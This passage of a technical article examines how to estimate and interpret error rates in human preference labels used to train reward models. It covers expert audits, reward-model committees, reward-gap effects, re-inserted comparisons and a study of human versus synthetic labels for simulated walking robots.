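This version accounts for shared mistakes, because b is the chance that the expert makes the same mistake as the annotator. With independent errors, a and b both equal δ. But if a = 8% and b = 30%, a disagreement rate of 25% implies an error rate of 27%, so the correction can also raise the estimate above the raw disagreement rate. Researchers need some comparisons with known answers to measure a and b separately.

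The correction also magnifies sampling error. If n is the number of comparisons in the audit and m the number of test items used to measure δ, the standard error of the simpler estimate is approximately

√( d(1 − d)/n + (1 − 2ε)² · δ(1 − δ)/m ) / (1 − 2δ)

With 400 audited comparisons and 200 test items, the 95% interval for the 19% estimate is about 13% to 25%. If the experts erred on 30% of pairs instead of 10%, the same amount of data would give a margin of about 15 points either way.

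*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately, partly because of this growth in variance. It also shows that applying one measurement of the judge's accuracy to several models can bias the comparison between them. Comparisons between feedback rounds can be biased in the same way. Suppose the annotators' error rate stays at 19%, but the experts' error rate, δ, rises from 10% to 18% because the answers have become harder to tell apart. The disagreement rate then rises from 25% to 30%, and anyone who still uses δ = 10% will report that the annotators' error rate rose from 19% to 25%. Researchers should therefore measure δ again in each round they compare.

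### Two expert audits

On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students re-labelled 160 random votes on contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The published agreement rates are enough to apply both formulas. The disagreement between the two experts gives δ, and the average disagreement between users and experts gives d:

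| GPT-4-Turbo against | Users and experts disagree (d) | Experts disagree | Experts' error rate (δ) | Users' error rate (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 25% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22% | 21% | 12% | 13% |

The difference between 22% and 13% may be due to chance because the samples are small. In the contests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, users appear about as accurate as the experts who spent minutes on each pair. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no true answer, and most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to user mistakes. It puts that extra disagreement at 5 to 10 percentage points, but the published rates imply about 14 points for one opponent and 1 point for the other.

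On the Reddit summaries, labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other only 73% of the time. Taken at face value, this means an error rate of 16% for the researchers and 10% for the labelers. But the labelers probably learned some of the researchers' mistakes, which would make 10% too low. The researchers had trained them partly by showing them which summary the researchers preferred and why, and kept only those who agreed with them often enough. The labelers may still have been better at the task.

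Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The formula for repeated labels would give an error rate under 3%, but the judgements of people who have just settled on an answer together are not independent. An audit should therefore record the experts' separate judgements before any discussion.

### Committees of reward models

An expert audit covers a few hundred comparisons, whereas a committee of reward models can check a whole dataset. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, ran eight high-scoring reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. For each label, they counted how many models scored the human's preferred answer higher.

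| Models that agree with the human label | Helpful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

A majority of the committee disagreed with about 26% of the labels. Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys, and all eight models disagreed.

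To find out what explained the votes, Yeh and colleagues had three people re-label 40 comparisons from each of the four groups. The annotators could also answer that both options were good or both bad. They agreed with the original label more often when more models had agreed with it. Of the labels that both the whole committee and most of the new annotators opposed, 64% were clear mistakes. If that share held for every label that the whole committee opposed, clear mistakes in that group would make up just under 5% of the dataset.

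Much of the other opposition does not indicate an error. In the harmless part of the data, the new annotators often found both answers bad, for example because both gave usable advice on cheating in an exam. The original annotators and the reward models had to pick one anyway. The 39% of harmless labels that most of the committee opposed therefore cannot be an error rate in the usual sense. This also matters in practice because developers sometimes use such votes to flip or remove labels.

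Eight votes also carry less information than eight independent votes would. If each pair of judges' errors has correlation ρ, n judges carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.44, eight judges carry about as much as two independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar finding for nine leading AI judges, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Choosing the best models may increase the correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more strongly correlated errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

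*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared mistakes among the judges or noisy human labels could produce this pattern, and the study could not separate the possible causes.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the Anthropic data, compared with the committee's 26%, and between 1.4% and 48% of four other datasets. The gap on the Anthropic data may partly be because the committee compared two answers to the same prompt, while Pan and colleagues treated each answer separately, and an answer that won its comparison can still look poor on its own.

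### The figure of 19% to 37%

Papers on label noise sometimes state that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give this range in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* and credit it to Zheng and colleagues. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth.

The original study had no ground truth and measured how often human judges agreed with each other. Its 58 judges were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues describe as more skilled than average crowd workers, and they compared chatbot answers to 80 questions. On the opening questions, two judges agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives exactly 19% and 37%, so the range appears to be two rates of disagreement between people.

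If the judges' errors were independent, 81% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%. If the judges tended to make the same errors, the true rate could be well above that. The same formula cannot be applied to the 63% figure, because a judge who calls a tie may disagree with one who picks a winner even though neither preferred the worse answer. The study therefore does not support the claim that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels are wrong.

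### When disagreement is not error

The formulas treat every disagreement as evidence of a mistake, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements have other causes. They studied two datasets with several labels per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of one and 24% of the other. When they sorted samples of these cases by cause, response length played a part in 38% and 44% of them. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. Other common causes were formatting and vague prompts.

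Hallucinations and other errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each. If two people want answers of different lengths, each label can be right for the person who gave it, but an error rate measured against a single standard counts the minority preference as a mistake.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the deeper objection that some annotators may have no preference until someone asks for one, in which case there is no true preference for their label to match or contradict. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers. In one dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, the same person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.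 In another, someone rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

It is unclear how often comparison labels reflect no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of 44 repeated ratings reflected none, but they had selected those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Rating one answer on a 100-point scale is also a different task from choosing between two. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

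Asking the same person twice helps distinguish differences in taste from unstable answers. Suppose two people disagree on 27% of comparisons, but a person shown the same pairs again weeks later reverses only 10% of their choices. The formula for repeated labels then gives a random error rate of about 5% per label. Most of the disagreement between people must then come from stable differences, which may be differences in taste or mistakes that one person makes consistently.

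Checking answers against a narrower standard, such as factual accuracy, can show that some of these stable choices are mistakes. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers whether answers contained factual errors, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The workers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall grew when the model wrote in an assertive tone. Differences in taste can't explain this, because the question was about facts. Since many workers trusted the same confident answers, measuring how often they agreed would not reveal these mistakes.

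An overall preference is harder to judge by this standard. When Hosking and colleagues asked other workers to rate overall quality by the criteria they thought important, factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Someone who knowingly prefers a clear answer with a small factual error has not necessarily made a mistake. But people are sometimes willing to change their labels on reflection. When a judge's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the judge GPT-4's reasoning. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, though some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

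The instructions to annotators can settle in advance much of what counts as an error. If they put factual accuracy first, preferring the only answer with a factual error is wrong, whatever the annotator's taste. Suppose experts check 400 comparisons and find 80 in which exactly one answer contains a factual error. If annotators preferred that answer in 20 of the 80, the error rate on those pairs is 25%. If the experts' checks are right, at least 5% of the 400 labels are wrong, even if every disagreement on the other 320 pairs is a matter of taste.

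## Separating harder comparisons from worse labelling

If the error rate rises during training, the annotators may have become careless, or their pairs may only have become harder to compare. Rest, retraining or new staff can fix carelessness, but they do little when two responses are almost equally good. Researchers can't tell which problem they have from the overall rate, because both can produce the same figure.

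### Errors at a given reward gap

An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula makes more errors on pairs that are closer in reward. The error rate is 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the reward gap and β is the annotator's sensitivity. With β = 1, the error rate is about 5% at a gap of 3 and 38% at a gap of 0.5, even though the annotator is equally skilled in both cases.

Only the product βΔ matters, so halving an annotator's sensitivity β has the same effect as halving every gap Δ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call the two effects "always coupled". Their argument holds for any formula in which accuracy rises with the gap.

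People do seem to label more accurately when the gap in true reward between two clips is larger. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves, with 60 pairs at each gap size, and their labels matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same in *CLARIFY* on two robot-arm tasks and a walking task. Their labellers also skipped more pairs when the gap was small.

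Letting people skip comparisons can hide much of the difficulty. In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people saw 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and chose which video was closer to a reference in body height and tilt. For the pairs with the smallest gaps, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time, but were right on more than 80% of the pairs they decided. If they had guessed at random on the rest, their error rate would have been between 30% and 38% instead of below 20%.

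### The average over a feedback round

A feedback round contains pairs with many different gaps. Suppose the gaps (first option minus second) follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation a. The annotator perceives each gap with a normal error of standard deviation τ, and picks whichever option seems better. The error rate for the round is then

ε = arctan(τ/a) / π

with the arctangent in radians. To see why, divide each gap by a and each perception error by τ, and plot the two results as a point on a plane. Both coordinates now have the same spread, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The wrong labels fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(τ/a), out of a full circle of 2π.

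If an annotator's perception error τ stays at 1 while the spread of reward gaps a falls from 3 to 1, the error rate rises from about 10% to 25%. It reaches 41% if a falls to 0.3. The error rate also rises from about 10% to 25% if a stays at 3 and τ grows from 1 to 3. Sorting the labels by reward gap separates the two cases. On pairs with a gap of 2, the annotator with τ = 1 still errs 2% of the time, while the one whose τ has grown to 3 errs 25% of the time.

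The logistic annotator gives nearly the same averages if τ is about 1.7/β. Sun and colleagues calculate average accuracies of 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3%, which fit a logistic annotator when β times the spread of the gaps is 1, 1.41, 2 and 3.16. The 33.6% of wrong labels in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* would correspond to a product a little above 0.9 if the gaps in that experiment were roughly normal. So an attentive annotator can get a third of the labels wrong when most gaps are small.

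### When gaps narrow and widen

The model predicts that error rates will rise as a policy improves only if the reward gaps between clips shrink. If a robot's clips come to earn ten times as much reward but still vary by the same percentage, the gaps grow tenfold. The gaps shrink when the policy becomes so consistent that any two of its clips earn nearly the same reward.

The gaps can also be small at the start of training. Kadokawa and colleagues point out that two equally bad behaviours are as hard to rank as two equally good ones, even when they look quite different. If the spread of the gaps rises from 0.5 among aimless early clips to 3 in mid-training and then falls to 1, the error rate of an annotator with τ = 1 falls from 35% to 10% and then rises to 25%.

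A new discovery by the policy can widen the gaps again. Suppose a robot arm succeeds at its task in a share q of its clips. A pair contains one success and one failure with probability 2q(1 − q), and such a pair has a wide gap. If the annotator errs on 5% of these pairs and 30% of all others, the error rate moves as follows:

| Clips that succeed | Pairs with one success and one failure | Error rate |
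|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 18% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 27.6% |

If the arm then starts to learn a second skill, the error rate falls again. Many robot tasks have such stages. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of moving a block, in which people can judge where the robot puts the block only after it has learned to grasp one. The model doesn't give the length of each phase for a walking robot or a language model, so that has to be measured.

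How the policy learns also affects the gaps. Usually each version of the policy continues training from the last, which Kadokawa and colleagues say keeps its behaviours similar. They instead trained a new policy from scratch after every reward model update and asked annotators to compare it with earlier ones.

### How the choice of pairs changes the rate

The program that selects pairs can make a round harder without any change in the policy. *S-EPOA* includes a proof, using a standard approximation, that if reward models' errors are equally large on every pair, choosing the pairs on which the models disagree most favours small gaps. This is because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest at zero. Suppose one model overestimates a gap by 1 and another underestimates it by 1. They give the first option a 73% and a 27% chance of being preferred if the true gap is 0, but 99.8% and 98.2% if it is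 5.

The same approximation implies that the selection rule favours near-ties only weakly while the reward models are inaccurate, and more strongly as they improve. The selection rule alone could therefore raise the error rate over training. But the assumption of equal errors will sometimes fail. When the policy does something new, the models may disagree about it even though one clip is plainly better.

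Hejna and Sadigh ran into this problem when they replaced their synthetic annotator with a person. They found that pairs chosen for disagreement "often look identical to humans", differing only slightly in the positions of a robot's joints. They let people skip such pairs, chose more pairs at random and left more training time between feedback sessions.

In their main human experiment, one expert user trained policies on four simulated tasks, with 36 to 100 queries per task. The researchers recorded how often the user's answers agreed with the true reward, how often they contradicted it and how often the user skipped a query. They compared PEBBLE, an existing method whose reward model starts with no knowledge of other tasks, with their own method, whose reward model had already trained on other tasks.

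On the two robot-arm tasks, closing a window and closing a door, the user skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the pre-trained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh think the pre-trained model led the arm to interact with objects sooner, which made the clips differ more. Among the last queries for the window task, one from their method paired a closed window with an open one, while one from PEBBLE paired two similar arm positions.

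The user trained both methods' policies for a task in parallel at one computer, so practice and fatigue are unlikely to explain the difference. This makes the comparison better than one between early and late rounds, though it rests on one person and two runs per method. The study reports totals for each task, not error rates over the course of training. Those rates would have been hard to interpret, because the first half of the pairs in the robot-arm runs were random and disagreement influenced the choice only later. A rise in errors at the halfway point could have come from the new selection rule alone.

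In a follow-up, four users each gave 48 preferences per policy on a task in which a jointed arm reaches for a hidden target. The two methods' pairs were about equally hard to judge on this task. The policies trained with Hejna and Sadigh's method performed well until a user's agreement with the true reward fell below 75%. That threshold is approximate, since a measured agreement of 75% on 48 comparisons has a 95% interval of 61% to 85%.

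*CLARIFY* gives a cleaner measure of the selection effect because its clips came from fixed recordings, which the policy could not change. On a walking task, human labels matched the true reward for 66.7% of the decided pairs chosen for disagreement and 87.1% of those chosen to be easy to tell apart. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs per selection rule, but a 20-point difference is as large as many of the changes researchers might hope to detect over training.

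### Holding the mix of gaps fixed

If the true reward is known, researchers can remove most of this effect by sorting every round's comparisons into the same bands of reward gap. The overall error rate is each band's error rate multiplied by its share of the comparisons, added up over the bands. In this example, three late rounds have the same overall rate for different reasons:

| Round | Share of narrow gaps | Error rate on wide gaps | Error rate on narrow gaps | Overall |
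|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Late, harder pairs | 70% | 5% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Late, more random flips | 20% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 22.5% |
| Late, some of both | 45% | 9% | 39% | 22.5% |

When the pairs get harder, the error rate within each band stays the same, and the overall rate rises only because a larger share of pairs have narrow gaps. When random flips increase, the mix of pairs stays the same, but the annotator accidentally reverses about 16% of labels. These flips raise the error rate most on wide gaps, where nearly every label had been right, so a rising error rate on easy pairs is a good warning sign of carelessness.

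When both causes are present, a standard decomposition divides the change between them. Let s₁ and s₂ be a band's share in the two rounds, and ε₁ and ε₂ its error rates. Summed over the bands,

effect of the mix = (s₂ − s₁) × (ε₁ + ε₂) / 2

effect of the labelling = (ε₂ − ε₁) × (s₁ + s₂) / 2

In the last row of the table, the change in the mix of pairs accounts for 6.9 points of the 12.5-point increase in the error rate, and the change in labelling accounts for 5.6. A simpler option is to average each later round's error rates across the difficulty bands, weighting each band by its share of pairs in the early round. This standardised error rate is 10% for the round with harder pairs, 22.5% for the round with more flips and 15% for the round with some of both.

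A standardised rate can be imprecise when the new pairs differ greatly from the old ones. If w is the weight of a band and n its number of decided comparisons in the later round, the standard error is the square root of the sum of w²ε(1 − ε)/n over the bands. Suppose a late round has 200 decided comparisons, but only 20 are in the wide-gap band, which has 80% of the weight. If the band rates are still 5% and 30%, the margin of error is about 8 points.

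The bands also have to be narrow. In a band from 1 to 3, the gaps might cluster around 2.5 early in training and around 1.2 later. With β = 1, the error rate in that band would rise from 8% to 23% with no change in the annotator. Researchers with enough data can avoid this problem by fitting a curve to each round, with one parameter for the sensitivity β and another for the chance of a random flip. If the error rate rises but the same curve fits both rounds, the pairs have become harder. A lower β means the annotator has become less sensitive to the gap, and a higher chance of a flip means the annotator is making more random mistakes.

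Even with a good fit, this approach relies on pairs with equal reward gaps being equally hard to compare. That assumption fails if people judge more than the summed reward, as Knox and colleagues found they do. The same gap may also be harder to see between two fast robots than between two slow ones. The error rate within a band of gaps can then rise even though the annotators are as good as before.

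### Re-inserting old comparisons

Researchers can separate harder comparisons from worse labelling by showing annotators some old comparisons again in every round. The difficulty of these pairs stays the same, however researchers measure it. If annotators still err on 10% of the old pairs while their error rate on new ones rises to 22.5%, the new pairs are harder for them. If the error rate on the old pairs rises too, the labelling has probably become worse.

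Exam boards have long used a version of this check, known as trend scoring. NAEP, the US national school assessment, measured agreement within a year separately from drift between years. A second scorer marked 5% or 25% of the current answers, depending on sample size, to measure agreement. Scorers also re-marked a pool of answers from an earlier assessment to detect drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe two main ways to choose the old answers: equal numbers from each score level, or numbers in proportion to how often each score was originally given.

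The choice affects the measured error rate. If half of the old comparisons have narrow gaps, an annotator with the early error rates in the table above will mislabel 17.5% of the set. The rate for the whole early round was 10%, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that labelling had got worse. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the same problem can distort agreement rates in exams. Reweighting the answers corrects the expected value, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

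For preference labels, the check could work like this:

1. Take about 200 decided comparisons from the early rounds, with enough in each band of reward gap, and settle which option is better in each.
2. Mix them unmarked among the new comparisons in every round, in random order and with the two options on random sides.
3. Keep the repeated labels out of the reward model's training data.
4. Count how many old pairs go from right to wrong between two rounds, and how many go from wrong to right.

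If 8 labels become wrong and 6 become right, there is no sign of a change. If 20 become wrong and 6 become right, the error rate on the 200 pairs has risen by 7 points, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This method, called McNemar's test, counts only the pairs whose labels changed, and needs fewer pairs than a test on two separate samples.

The method also works for written answers, where nobody can calculate a reward gap. Experts label the old pairs once, and every round reuses those labels. The experts will have made some mistakes, but they don't label later answers, which they might find harder, so their mistakes stay the same in every round and can't create a false trend.

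But annotators may remember pairs they have already seen and repeat their earlier answer without judging again. Researchers can instead draw a new random sample each round from a large store of old comparisons, though this requires more comparisons. They should also avoid giving feedback on the repeats. *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot clips, repeats a pair after about every ten new ones and shows an encouraging message if the answer matches the earlier one. This may keep people attentive, but it also shows them that the system rewards consistency.

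A small set of repeats can miss real drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators judged whether examples were annoying, and each saw 80 hidden repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another labelled on a different day. But only two of this annotator's labels on the repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is too few changes to confirm a shift.

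Old and new comparisons are most useful together:

| Error rate on old pairs | Error rate on new pairs with the same gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady, but more gaps are narrow | Harder comparisons |
| Rising | Rising | Worse labelling |
| Steady | Rising | New behaviour misleads the annotators, or the gap understates the difficulty |
| Falling | Steady or falling, but more gaps are narrow | Better labelling of harder comparisons |

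In the last case the overall error rate may hardly move at all, so a flat curve is no proof that nothing has changed.

### Practice, fatigue, staff and instructions

If the labelling itself has changed, practice or fatigue may be the cause, and both can act within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One of them improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked this person as a clear example of drift, so the pattern may not be typical. But it shows why old comparisons need random positions within a session, since if they always came first, they would measure only rested annotators.

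Fatigue may also leave traces that researchers can detect without knowing the right answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measures runs of identical labels from three annotators. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, with a clear trend for two of the three annotators. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. If the options in each comparison appear on random sides, runs of "left" or "right" should average two labels, so a much higher average suggests that someone is pressing one key without looking.

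Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain, for instance from labelling distressing material, might shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Such a shift would not average out, and agreement checks would miss it. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. Repeating old comparisons with settled answers would reveal the shift if it changed which option people preferred.

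New staff can change the error rate even if nobody's accuracy changes. If annotators with a 10% error rate do all the work in one round, and newcomers with a 20% error rate do half of it in the next, the overall rate rises to 15%. Researchers can check for this by recording who gave each label and comparing error rates only for people who worked in both rounds. They should also assign pairs at random, because experienced annotators may otherwise get the hardest ones.

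Changed instructions can alter which answer counts as right. For one running robot, the *S-EPOA* labellers had to prioritise standing upright and use speed only to break ties. If a project adopted that rule halfway through but kept measuring errors against speed alone, the error rate could rise suddenly on both old and new comparisons. To measure the rise, researchers can have all labellers judge the same old comparisons for a single round, half using the old instructions and half using the new ones.

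## Tracking labels over training: simulated walking robots

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared human labels with the true reward in ten successive feedback rounds. They mainly wanted to know whether synthetic annotators are a fair substitute for people in research. Christiano and colleagues had found that human labels on simulated robots ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, but they had only one human run per task and did not investigate what caused the difference.

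### Ten rounds, fifty people per pair

The robot was the walker, a two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions. Its three separate tasks were standing, walking and running. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, moving at random for the first 1,000 and exploring without a goal for the next 9,000. The first feedback round came at step 10,000 and the others followed every 20,000 steps, with the tenth and last at step 190,000. The policies then trained for the remaining 310,000 steps without new labels.

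In each round, a program picked the 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. Fifty people judged each pair, and each person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded a pair if the majority answered "cannot tell", which happened for at most 27 of the 200 pairs in any round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model, and repeated this with ten different draws. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

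For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on labels from an error-free synthetic annotator, and others directly on the true reward. They also looked up which clip the synthetic annotator would have chosen in every pair that people had judged. The match rate is the share of these pairs on which the human and synthetic labels were the same.

Taking the majority vote of fifty annotators removes nearly all random labeling errors. Even if every annotator pressed the wrong key one time in ten, the majority would almost never be wrong on an obvious pair. The mismatches in this study therefore come mostly from ties, pairs that divided the annotators, and mistakes or aims that many annotators shared. Collecting only one label per pair would produce more errors on the same clips.

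### The match rate by round

The policies had no information about their tasks before the first round, so people judged the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. After the researchers dropped 27 pairs, the majority label matched the true reward on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The difference between walking and standing could easily be chance, but agreement for running is clearly lower.

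Since the clips were identical, the lower match for running must come from the task. One possible reason is that the running reward has a much higher target speed, so an untrained robot's slow shuffles hardly affect it. Most of the difference in reward between two early clips then comes from posture, while people looking for the robot that runs better may have judged by movement instead.

In the second round, the match rate dropped sharply for standing and running, and less for walking. Over the ten rounds, walking had the highest match rate and standing the lowest. The rate for walking dropped again in the last two rounds, while the rates for standing and running rose slightly.

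The slight rises may be due to chance. With 200 pairs in each round and a match rate near 70%, two rounds have to differ by about 9 percentage points before chance becomes unlikely. Using fifty annotators per pair makes each label more stable, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from sampling only 200 pairs.

The drop in the second round may have come from the way the program chose pairs. In the first round, the reward models had not been trained on any labels, so their disagreements had little to do with the task. From the second round on, the models had been trained on labels, and Mu and colleagues showed that choosing pairs by disagreement can favour small reward gaps. The policies had also trained for 20,000 steps between the two rounds, so the clips had changed.

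### Ties and differences in aim

A mismatch is not always an error. People could call a tie, but the synthetic annotator did so only if two clips had exactly the same reward, which never happened in the first round. Every tie from the crowd therefore lowered the match rate. If m is the match rate and t the share of ties, the error rate among decided comparisons is

ε = 1 − m / (1 − t)

Metcalf and colleagues show the ties in plots without giving the share of majority labels that were ties, but they describe it as similar for the three tasks in the first round. It cannot have been above 25%, because only 25% of the walking labels failed to match. This limits the first-round error rates:

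| Task | Match rate | Error rate with no ties | Error rate with 25% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 29% | 5% |
| Walk | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Run | 58% | 42% | 23% |

If the shares of ties were about equal, the crowd misjudged at least a fifth of the decided pairs for running. For standing and walking, the error rate could have been anywhere from very low to more than a quarter.

Ties could also explain the late drop for walking. If the match rate fell from 80% to 70% while the share of ties rose from 10% to 20%, the error rate among decided comparisons would barely change, from 11% to 12.5%. In the last round, ties were about as common as preferences in the crowd's answers for walking and running. It is less clear whether ties had been increasing, because Metcalf and colleagues describe a steady decline after a rise around step 90,000, but also a new increase after step 110,000.

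The late drop could also come from a difference between the labelling instructions and the true reward. The instructions for walking, taken from Christiano and colleagues, put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre to break ties. The true reward, as Cao and colleagues describe it, multiplies a score for standing upright by a score for speed that stops rising at 1 m/s. Once both robots in a pair exceed that speed, the reward depends only on posture, but a person who follows the instructions may well choose the faster one.

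The same problem would not arise for running until the robot was much faster, which fits the lack of a late drop in that task. The explanation also fits what the policy learned, since the robot trained on human labels for walking ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, some of the late "errors" came from people following the instructions.

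### Rising agreement between annotators

While the match rate moved in different directions, annotators agreed with each other more and more. Metcalf and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give the same answer to the same pair. Pₑ is the probability that they would agree if everyone answered at random but used each option as often as the real annotators did. It equals the sum of the squares of each option's share of the answers. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

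Kappa, calculated over all three tasks, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people chose each clip 35% of the time, called a tie 20% of the time and answered "cannot tell" 10% of the time, Pₑ would be about 0.30. Two annotators would then give the same answer 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.1 and 61% of the time at 0.45.

The increase came mainly from people choosing the same clip more often, rather than agreeing more often that two clips were tied. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the comparisons became easier, perhaps because one clip was clearly better in more of the pairs. This explanation is in tension with another of their main findings, that labelling becomes harder as the policy approaches the target behaviour.

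Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels. Take two imaginary crowds of fifty people who must always choose a clip:

- In the first crowd, each person chooses the better clip 60% of the time, independently of the others. Kappa is only 0.04, but the majority chooses the worse clip on just 6% of pairs.
- In the second crowd, 85% of people choose the better clip on most pairs, but 85% choose the worse one on the remaining 30%. Kappa is 0.49, and the majority is wrong on 30% of pairs.

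The standing task looks more like the second crowd. By the eighth round, most of its pairs had high agreement, whereas walking and running had about as many pairs with low agreement as with high. Yet standing had the lowest match with the true reward over the whole run. People increasingly agreed about which robot stood better, but the true reward was often higher for the other robot.

### Results for the trained policies

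Metcalf and colleagues scored each policy by its normalised return, which is the true reward it earned divided by the true reward that a policy trained directly on the true reward earned at the same point in training. They averaged this ratio over a stretch of training. A score of 1 means that training on the labels worked as well as training on the true reward.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
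|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first two rows come from a separate test in which policies trained for 20,000 steps after one round of labels. Human labels did better on all three tasks. Even the policy trained on the true reward had barely begun to learn running, so the 1.01 for that task does not mean that the robot could run.

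Metcalf and colleagues attribute the better results from labels with mistakes than from perfect ones to the ties. If two clips differ in reward by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better one a 52% chance of being preferred. A tie trains the reward model towards 50%, which is nearly right, while a synthetic label trains it towards 100%. The synthetic label orders the clips correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it with a synthetic annotator that could call ties on close pairs.

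The advantage of human labels disappeared in the average over all ten rounds. After the last round, the synthetic labels led on every task, by 0.35 for standing, 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running. The gap was largest for standing, the task that a policy with the true reward learns most easily. *Preference Transformer* similarly reports that standard methods do better with synthetic labels than with human ones on some easy tasks, including locomotion.

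Synthetic labels have an advantage in this comparison because the same reward produces the labels and scores the policies. If people want the robot to behave slightly differently from what the reward favors, a policy that satisfies them will score lower. In the drone study by Merk and colleagues, annotators often disagreed with the hand-written reward, yet the policy trained on their labels performed the intended loop both in simulation and on a real drone.

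### Training on pairs with high agreement

If agreement were a good guide to label quality, a reward model should learn more from the pairs on which people agreed most. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round labels. They trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random, and measured the normalised return after 30,000 steps:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
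|---|---|---|---|
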